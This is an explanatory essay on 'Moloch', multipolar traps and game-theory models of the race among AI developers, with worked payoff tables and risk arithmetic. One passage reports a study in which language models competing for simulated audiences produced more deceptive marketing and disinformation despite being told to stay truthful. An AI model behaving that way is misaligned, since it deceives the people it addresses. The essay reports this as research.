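# Moloch, the AI race and the choice between developers

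## What does "Moloch" mean, and why is the word used of AI development?

"Moloch" is a nickname for a situation in which competitors each give up something they value to keep up with one another, and all end up worse off. It is formally called a multipolar trap, because there are many competitors and none controls the rest. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the word this sense in a 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch". Many people, including some at AI companies, have since applied it to the race to build advanced AI. They argue, roughly, that most of the companies would rather go slower and take more care, but each expects to lose its place if it does so alone, so they all hurry.

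### Where the name comes from

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a false god whose worshippers sacrifice children. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the name from there to the present. Fritz Lang put Moloch into his film *Metropolis*. Allen Ginsberg got the idea from Lang and built the second part of his 1955 poem "Howl" around it, repeating the name 39 times. Ginsberg asks what ate people's minds and imaginations, and his answer is Moloch, which he describes as made of prisons, banks, armies and smokestacks.

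Readers often take Ginsberg's Moloch to mean capitalism. Alexander thought that was a large part of it but too narrow. He was interested in the poem's underlying question of who keeps a state of affairs going if everyone hates it. His answer is that nobody does. Each person responds sensibly to what the others are doing, and the result is something none of them would have picked. "Moloch" is shorthand for the set of incentives behind this process. Alexander argued that giving the process a demon's name is useful because it makes people notice how little it resembles an agent, since it has no plan or wishes.

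In the general pattern, people or firms compete for one thing, such as profit or territory, and get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else, such as clean water or leisure. Those who refuse fall behind those who accept. Once everybody has accepted, their relative positions are about the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. Ruby and Ravid give an academic example in *Moloch*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI safety researchers. Scientists spend more and more hours on grant applications because their peers do, but the total amount of grant money stays the same. A scientist who opts out loses funding to those who don't. If they all promised to cap their hours, each would gain by breaking the promise.

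### The lake and the island

Alexander's best-known example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms. It comes from an earlier text, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), which he later reposted with a warning that it no longer fully reflected his views. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm in the lake by $1 a month, so with all of them polluting, nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install it, and each earns $700 a month.

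One farmer, Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he now makes $999 while his neighbours make $699. They notice and start to copy him.

| Farms without a filter | Each of these earns | Each farm still filtering earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Once four hundred farms have switched off their filters, Steve earns less than he did when everyone filtered. He still has no reason to turn his filter back on, because a farm gains $299 a month by switching off, whatever the others do. Each filter costs $300 a month and brings the farms on the lake $1,000 in total, but the farmer who pays for it gets only $1 of that benefit.

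Steve then proposes a pact, and everyone signs it except Mike, who makes $999 while the rest make $699. The pact fails for the same reason the filters did. Alexander's solution is regulation, with Steve declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening anyone who doesn't filter. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't work, since waste drifts across property lines. Alexander thinks real fisheries support his argument. Fishermen heard the warnings about the northern cod, but none wanted to leave fish for his competitors, and the stock collapsed.

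In another of Alexander's examples, unlike the one about fish farmers, nobody has to calculate anything. A few rats arrive on an island full of food. They live well and spend their spare time making art. They also breed, and after some generations the island holds ten thousand rats, as many as it can feed, so some must starve in every generation. One sect gives up art and uses the time to look for food, so slightly fewer of its members starve. Its share of the population grows each generation until no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. Sects that limit their births or ration the island's nuts before they run out also die out.

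The rats that cared about art left fewer descendants, so art declined without any rat deciding it was worthless. This is the harsher version of the argument, because changing minds doesn't help. One could hope to persuade Steve in the lake example, but a rat persuaded to care about art would also leave fewer descendants. Alexander concedes that real evolution is less strict than this, but he sees companies in a sufficiently cutthroat industry the same way, since an employer who wants to pay decent wages may go bankrupt and leave the market to employers who don't.

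Two plainer terms share much of the same meaning. A *coordination failure* is an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together, such as a thousand farms with their filters off. A *race to the bottom* is competition in which each firm lowers its standards because its rivals do. In the AI debate, these are usually safety standards. Some coordination failures involve no race. Alexander mentions scientists who keep using poor statistical methods because nobody gains by switching first, so their field fails to improve but doesn't get steadily worse.

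### What holds the pattern back

If this were the whole story, everyone would already live like the rats. Alexander names four things that prevent it.

Resources may be plentiful for a while. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it don't need to fight over every scrap until the carcass runs low. Alexander thinks people today live in such a period. Physical limits also restrict how much anyone can usefully sacrifice. Even a slave owner who cares only about output has to let the slaves eat and sleep. Many competitions also reward giving people what they want, which Alexander calls "utility maximization". A coffee grower can't let the coffee get too bad or the buyers will leave. This protection fails when customers can't see the harm. If a grower finds a pesticide that raises yields but slowly poisons coffee drinkers without their knowledge, competition pushes every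 grower to use it.

The last force is coordination, meaning agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments are the obvious example, but students who shun classmates for cheating also enforce an agreement on a small scale.

Alexander feared that technology would weaken the first three. Machines don't get tired, populations that can copy themselves use up any surplus, and a company that needs neither human workers nor human customers has little reason to please them. That would leave coordination as almost the only restraint, and he doubted it would be strong enough. Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he is too pessimistic, because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and the result would change if they were only 95% selfish.

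For AI, the point about customers seems the most immediate. People who use a chatbot quickly notice if it is slow or gets things wrong, and they can switch. They are much less likely to notice that its maker cut short a safety test, especially if the danger is to the public and some years away. So competition for customers can improve the qualities they notice in AI products but do little for others, such as safety.

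### How the idea passed to AI companies

Alexander's essay itself ended by discussing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If such a system pursued some arbitrary goal, it would be the final trap, but if it shared human values and could hold off every competitor permanently, it could end such traps. That hope conflicts somewhat with how people now use the essay, because if one winner determines the outcome, a company that trusts its own values more than its rivals' has another reason to build superintelligence first.

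Liv Boeree, a former poker champion with a degree in physics, did the most to bring the word to a general audience, with a TED talk in October 2023. According to an outline of the talk, Video Highlight's *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, she began with influencers who use beauty filters because all the others do, and no longer gain anything by it, and with news editors who chase clicks. She then turned to AI companies sacrificing safety testing as they compete for computing power, money and talent.

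A few months later she explained the idea to the physician Eric Topol on his podcast, in the episode *Liv Boeree*. She compared it to a stadium where a few people at the front stand up to see better. The people behind them have to stand too, and soon the whole crowd is standing with no better view than before. The head of an AI company faces a similar choice. They may sincerely want to put safety first, but they know that competitors may not, and that if the company goes too slowly, those competitors will release their powerful systems first. So the company speeds up. Boeree thought the attitude of some executives was also part of the problem, and mentioned one who had boasted of making a competitor "dance" (Topol's page identifies him as Satya Nadella of Microsoft, speaking about Google). But she thought even perfectly enlightened leaders would face the same dilemma.

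In the talk, Boeree called on leaders to break the pattern and compete over safety instead. When she posted it on a forum and asked for feedback, a researcher who works on AI alignment and game theory liked everything except this part. The researcher wrote that willing leaders might change nothing, since a company could fire them. How much room leaders have to act differently, and what they would lose by doing so, matters more.

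By 2025 the word had reached technical papers. Language Log reprints the abstract of "Moloch's Bargain", in which Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The experiment tested how AI models behave when they compete, so it is not direct evidence about the companies that make them. The older use of the word also continues. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, released a podcast episode, *Visualizing Moloch*, about a short film on the AI race.

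### Who is in the race

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta close behind. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models released by these four between January and mid-November 2026, 12 of them in the last six weeks of that period (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI also belongs on the list. Amazon and Microsoft, long known in AI mainly as investors and suppliers of computing power, now build their own models (Shivam, *AI in 2026*, 2026).

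The ranking of AI developers depends on the measure used. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the mid-November rankings on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google held the top three places, followed by Meta and Anthropic, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. In a separate table for building web pages, Anthropic came first and OpenAI fifth. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post from the same month, instead describes a two-company race between Anthropic and OpenAI, with the two level on model scores and each worth about $1.2 trillion.

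The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Tencent. Moonshot's best model stood 22nd on Arena's overall list, 39 points behind the leader. Under the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. The votes record what users like, which is a poor guide to performance on the hardest tasks, so the real gap may well be larger. But no developer on the list has a comfortable lead, and Alexander's argument applies most strongly when nobody does.

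### What the insiders say

In September 2026 the Axios report *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* found executives and researchers at the leading companies describing a race that they could not safely slow on their own. They were asking governments, rivals and outside bodies to impose restraint on everyone. None of the people Axios quotes uses the word "Moloch", but they describe the same situation that Steve the fish farmer is in once four hundred filters have been turned off.

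Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the race. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same logic to countries when he said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

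These are statements by interested parties. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios notes that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports a blunter reply from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's permission. The same is true of Steve in the lake, who can turn his filter on whenever he likes, though it will cost him $299 a month. We would need evidence from outside the metaphor to know how large the equivalent cost is for an AI company and whether the company could bear it.

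### Better, and good enough

People outside the companies can't end the race, but they take part in it by paying for AI systems, accepting jobs with them and backing one company's proposals over another's. Many who fear the race settle on the *least-bad developer*, the one they judge least likely to cause serious harm, and they often choose Anthropic.

Judging a company "better than the alternatives" is easy to confuse with judging it "good enough". The first compares companies with each other, so one will always come out on top, however badly they all behave. The second compares a company with a fixed standard, such as whether it can reliably control what it builds. In his post, Hubinger judges his own employer, Anthropic, differently on the two questions. He believes it is "trying its best", but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one.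 Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, make a related point about the whole field: every company can regard itself as responsible while the race remains irresponsible.

If the structure of the AI race causes the harm, it is unclear whether picking the best company within it helps. A similar case is a lake where one fish farm filters half its waste and the others filter none. That farm is the cleanest, but it still pollutes, and the water is nearly as foul as it would be if it filtered nothing. Buying its fish might help if the neighbours then copied it, or if its owner used the money to campaign for a rule that bound every farm, but the money might also just pay for a bigger farm.

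## How can reasonable developers end up with an outcome none of them wants?

The fish farmers on Alexander's lake all behave sensibly, and the lake dies anyway. Economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models to find out when AI developers would end up the same way. The models leave out almost everything about real companies, and most of them take the chance of disaster as given, so we can't use them to estimate how dangerous the AI race is. But they are useful for working out which facts the outcome depends on.

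### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each go fast or go carefully, which means holding back until the system is safe. If both are careful, nobody wins or loses and each scores 0. If only one goes fast, it wins the race, and if both do, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains 10 points and the loser loses 10. But a system built fast may cause a disaster, which takes 90 points from both developers.

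Suppose the chance of disaster is 5%. A developer that goes fast alone can expect 95% of 10 minus 5% of 90, which is 5. Its careful rival can expect −14. If both go fast, their wins and losses cancel out on average, so each can expect −4.5 from the risk of disaster. In the table, A's score comes first.

| Disaster risk 5% | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A fast** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

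A does better by going fast whatever B does. If B goes fast, A gets −4.5 instead of −14, and if B doesn't, A gets 5 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so they both go fast and get −4.5 each, when they could have had 0. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The lake is one too, because a farmer gains $299 by switching off his filter whatever the others do.

Now raise the chance of disaster to 20% and change nothing else.

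| Disaster risk 20% | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A fast** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B is careful, going fast now gives A −10, so A prefers to be careful too. But if B goes fast, A still prefers to go fast (−18 rather than −26), because it faces the disaster either way and going fast at least gives it a chance of winning. This is an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each.

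A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has one, with both developers going fast. The assurance game has two, one with both careful and one with both fast. Both developers prefer the careful one, but if both are going fast, neither can do better by slowing down alone.

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because if A is certain that B will be careful, A gains 5 points by going fast. The payoffs have to change. A fine of 6 points for going fast would turn the game into an assurance game, and a fine of 10 would make being careful the better choice whatever the other developer did. In the assurance game, no fine is needed, but each developer needs enough reason to expect the other to be careful. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks there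 is more than a 44% chance that B will be. Inspections would help a lot here, but in the prisoner's dilemma they would help only if developers caught going fast were penalized.

The tables put illustrative numbers into a model from *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher. The post shows that the game changes from one type to the other when the chance of disaster passes W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad disaster would be. In the tables, this threshold is 10/100, or 10%. For someone who thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, which is odd given how often people justify the race by saying that a rival's victory would be terrible. But how bad losing would be does affect how much A needs to trust B. If A lost 20 points by losing the race instead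 of 10, A would have to be 55% sure of B.

One reader of the post objected that leaders may not weigh the outcomes as the author does. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning almost as much as survival. Two developers may also disagree about the risk, and one optimist is enough to start the race. If A believes the risk is 5% and B believes it is 20%, A goes fast regardless, and B, knowing this, goes fast too.

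Other payoffs can produce the same change of game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between racers who always play safe or always play unsafe. When the maximum risk is below about 51%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play unsafe. Between 51% and 92% there are two equilibria, and above 92% only the safe one remains. These thresholds are much higher than with the payoffs above because a disaster in this game wipes out only the racer's own winnings.

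### Racing to the precipice

Real developers have more than two options, since they can cut a few safety tests or many. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. This AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the safety level of the winning team alone.

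A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e, its *enmity*, is how much worse it considers that outcome than its own success. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. No team wants a disaster or is indifferent to safety.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that one has a lead of d in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by going below s − d. If it does, it can expect a payoff of just under s − d. If it stays out of the way, the leader's AI works with probability s and the rival gets (1 − e)s. So the rival undercuts the leader when

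s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore keep a safety level of at most s = d/e without letting the rival overtake it, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Both teams start at complete safety, with the leader ahead. The rival cuts its safety to just under 0.8, because winning at that level is worth almost 0.8 to it, while a safe victory by the leader is worth only 0.5. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to get back in front, and the two keep responding to each other's cuts until the leader is at 0.4 and the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win. At that point the rival gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it stops. Each cut made sense to the team that made it, but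 together the cuts lowered the leader's expected payoff from 1 to 0.4 and the rival's from 0.5 to 0.2.

Both the lead and the enmity make a big difference. If the lead is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but the enmity is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the chance falls from 60% to 20%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a related result for states. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

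### If the leader refuses to cut corners

The slide happens because the leader responds to each of the rival's safety cuts by cutting its own safety. Suppose instead that the leader fixes its safety at 1 in advance and cannot lower it later. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider that case, so the calculation here uses their rules but is not theirs.

The rival is 0.2 behind, so it can now win with any safety level below 0.8. Taking more risk than necessary would only reduce its own payoff, so it settles just under 0.8. The chance of disaster is then about 20%, compared with 60% when both teams race. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is half of 0.8, or 0.4, the same as if it had raced and won.

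This result is fragile. The rival has to believe the leader's promise, and the leader has to keep it even after seeing that it could win by lowering its safety level from 1 to 0.99. The rival also has to know how far behind it is. If it thought the gap might be 0.4, it would go below 0.6 to be sure of winning. The calculation also assumes that only the winner's safety matters. If a losing developer's system could also cause a disaster, both teams would have different incentives, and the result could change.

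The number of rivals matters even more. Suppose two rivals are 0.2 and 0.3 behind the leader. Once the leader has committed to restraint, these two race each other only 0.1 apart, and the winner can maintain a safety level of just 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 80%, so the leader's restraint has made things worse.

A large lead can also reverse the result. At enmity 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can race and still hold a safety level of 0.8. If it instead fixes its safety level at s = 1, the rival wins with a safety level of 0.6. At this enmity, fixing s = 1 reduces the risk only when the lead is smaller than a third.

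### More teams and more information

So far everyone has known everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own, and when the teams don't even know that, which they thought was close to the real situation at the time, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

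| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every column of the table, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When teams know each other's capabilities, this is because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. But adding teams makes the race safer in a case the table doesn't cover, where skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one.

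The effect of information is harder to guess. Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

In this model the smallest lead decides the race, so two teams that learn they are level have a strong incentive to cut corners. This does not show that AI developers should keep their progress secret. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, relaxes the assumption so that a small lead may only improve the odds of winning. States may then compete harder if they learn that they are close, or less if they learn that they are far apart. The case for openness is stronger when a small lead has less effect on who wins.

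### When the most reckless developer sets the level

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a race in which any developer's system can cause a catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Each developer decides how loosely to restrain its own system. A looser system is stronger and more likely to win, but if the loosest one exceeds some unknown limit, it causes a catastrophe for everyone.

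In any equilibrium of this game where players don't randomise, all players choose the same level of restraint, even if some care far more about safety than others. A player who is stricter than the loosest one lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk, because the loosest player sets the risk. So the stricter player relaxes until it matches the loosest. The player who values winning most therefore determines how much restraint the group can sustain. Everyone showing no restraint is also always an equilibrium.

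In Polborn's numerical example, a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and risk rises in proportion to looseness. If a system that is 1% stronger has about 3% better odds of winning, the safest equilibrium for two players has a 7% chance of disaster. If the same 1% improves the odds by about 35%, the chance of disaster is 42%. The players fear disaster equally in both cases, and the only difference is how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning.

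The players in these models calculate, but those in the evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) mostly copy whoever is doing well, rather like the rats on Alexander's island. A hundred virtual developers meet in pairs to race for a large prize. Some always follow safety procedures. Others never do, which makes them faster but exposes them to a setback that can wipe out their earnings. A third type follows them in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

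Suppose that in a short race, ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If everyone cuts corners, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, but a developer keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. The group therefore does better with everyone safe when the risk of a setback is above 33%. But a corner-cutter who meets a safe developer takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour still spreads at any risk below 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, where developers would do better if all were safe but end up mostly unsafe. The copying type doesn't prevent this, because it gives away a head start in the first round, which is enough to lose the prize in a short race.

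In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and the safe and copying types can take over. Below the dilemma zone, the developers are better off cutting corners, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm there. That warning depends on measuring welfare by the racers' average payoff. They checked that the results hold when racers share the damage from a setback, but a racer's payoff is still a poor proxy for the interests of everyone else.

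### Races that unfold over time

In the models described so far, the developers choose a level of safety once or follow a fixed rule. Several recent models represent the race over time, and in some of them the developers can slow down or stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profits. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance, from not at all to top speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

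Whether the firms race depends on the size of the risk. When it is low, they race, and pacing (slowing down so that safety work can keep up) can't last. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't, since a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, both are equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, because the result depends on what its rival does next.

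In one of their examples from this middle range, a leader slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing, then starts racing again when the rival catches up. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. That 1.5% difference is enough to make a profit-maximising firm reject the slowdown. If the rival had been willing to slow down too once it caught up, the leader's initial slowdown would have led to permanent safety.

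Faster safety research, a higher risk and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain in this model. Secrecy makes it harder, because if a firm's rival learns about its new systems only when they go on sale, the firm can cheat on a slowdown and build up a lead before the rival responds. Information has a very different effect in Armstrong's model because teams there choose only once, so knowing about a rival helps a team work out how many corners to cut. Teams that can react to each other can also use that knowledge to catch a cheat.

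Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) covers a simpler case in which a firm that stops can never restart. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If a firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Quicker detection doesn't always help, because with a middling level of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

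Greater danger doesn't produce restraint in every model of the AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-takes-all race between two identical players whose safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. In that race, a more harmful catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which deploying a system is rational for a player even though society as a whole loses by it.

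*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. Three identical labs each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. The model covers the period from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and finishing this period early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize. Gan assumes that racing labs get through it in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

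They race anyway because a lab deciding alone needs a much larger safety benefit to accept delay than the labs would need if they decided together. Gan measures this benefit by the fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Together, the labs would accept one more month of delay for a fall of 0.0025, while a lab on its own would require 0.083, or 33 times as much. A lab that speeds up alone adds only a third as much danger as all three speeding up together, but it keeps all of the gain, most of which is a better chance at the prize. If one lab alone slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve.

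These figures depend on the model's assumptions, as Gan makes clear, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the 27%. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The labs also choose one research share and keep it, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't watch each other and respond.

The models give different answers on whether more competitors make matters worse. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms share a fixed pool of resources, and with more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value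 for them. But in Polborn's earlier model, two players is the worst case, as long as the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a disaster. In that model's example, the chance of disaster falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five, because a slight edge is less likely to beat four rivals than one. It would be rash to support or oppose a merger of AI developers based on any one of these results.

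### What a leader's good intentions change

In these models, a disaster can happen even though nobody wants one. It is less clear how much good intentions would help.

In Polborn's model, cautious values do very little unless the most reckless player has them. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who at one point thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity with an atomic bomb. A player with Compton's values gains nothing from winning, but its restraint doesn't lower the risk at all while another player is less cautious.

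Armstrong's formula for the leader's safety level, s = d/e, is almost as discouraging, because it doesn't include the leader's own values. Here d is the leader's lead and e is the rival's enmity, which matters because the rival decides whether to undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and a rival whose enmity is 0.5, even a leader who cares only about safety can't maintain a safety level above 0.4 without losing first place.

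The leader's own enmity starts to matter if the leader can commit itself in advance, as in the calculation with s fixed at 1. A leader with enmity 0 would do so gladly, because the rival's victory at a safety level of 0.8 is worth 0.8 to it, while its own victory at 0.4 is worth only 0.4. A leader with enmity 1 gets nothing from the rival's victory, so it keeps racing and its safety level stays at 0.4. A developer can have this kind of enmity without malice if it sincerely believes that only it is fit to control powerful AI, and so regards even a rival's safe success as close to a catastrophe.

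Good intentions help more when developers can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits, and the economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also gave some weight to the harm to society. But each firm's choice still depends on what it expects from the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that would gladly stop if its rival did will race to disaster if each firm thinks the other is probably a fanatic.

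## How much does one careful developer reduce the total risk?

Suppose one developer stays in the race while taking far more care than its rivals. How much this helps everyone else depends on how the companies' separate risks combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways that individual contributions to a public good can combine. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer added the "weakest-link" case, in which the smallest contribution decides the outcome, and the "best-shot" case, in which the largest one does.

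Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city under attack to explain three ways that individual efforts can combine to protect a group. If the defence depends on the total strength of the wall, every builder's work counts. If the attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, one good builder is enough. AI safety has examples of all three.

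### Misuse of the least guarded model

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can choose which model to use. Suppose that, of five models, the one with the weakest safeguards gives an attacker a 10% chance of success and the other four give 2% each. An attacker who knows this uses the first model, so the risk is 10%. The risk stays at 10% even if one of the four more careful developers improves its safeguards until its model is no help at all.

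The least restricted models are often open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people can retrain such a model for harmful purposes or delete the code meant to prevent them. Russian hackers have already adapted and retrained open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Open-weight models are also not far behind the leading closed ones. In an independent test described by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kimi came out about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. A careful developer that restricts a model with dangerous hacking skills may therefore delay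 the spread of those skills by only months, though defenders can use that time to fix flaws.

The weakest-link rule fits misuse only roughly. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list three conditions it depends on. Attackers must know which model is least guarded, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by combining it with another. The researchers doubt all three. A terrorist might use the best-known model, or two models with different strengths. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, Britain's cybersecurity agency found attackers using illegal resellers of model access as well as cheap open models. Presumably some of them want something that the open models don't provide. So one company's safeguards reduce misuse, but the least guarded model still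 matters most.

Hirshleifer thought weakest-link cases were relatively hopeful, because nobody can slack and rely on others to make up for it. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) confirmed that people free-ride least in these cases and most in best-shot ones. But in Polborn's race the stricter developer also loses ground, so Hirshleifer's result is much less reassuring here.

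### Accidents at any company

Accidents come closest to the ordinary additive case, since every company adds its own chance of a disaster. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 5% chance of causing one, and a failure at one company makes a failure at another no more or less likely. Everyone is safe only if all five avoid disaster, and the chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77.4%. In general,

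total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p),

where p is each developer's risk and ∏ means multiplying together the values of 1 − p for all the developers.

| Risk at each developer | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Five at 5% | 22.6% |
| Four at 5%, one at 1% | 19.4% |
| Four at 5%, one at 0% | 18.5% |
| Five at 1% | 4.9% |

The careful developer in the second row cuts its own risk by four-fifths, but the total falls by only about a seventh. Even if it became perfectly safe, the total would still be 18.5%, so most of the possible reduction depends on the other four developers.

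These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody knows the real ones, and published guesses about the chance that AI destroys humanity differ enormously. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists one below 0.01% from the computer scientist Yann LeCun and figures of about 10–25% from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies. The last row of the table may also overstate what general care could achieve. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. They gave 18 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if business continued as usual. They still put five above 10%, and all 24 above 5%, if companies and governments all took cost-effective precautions.

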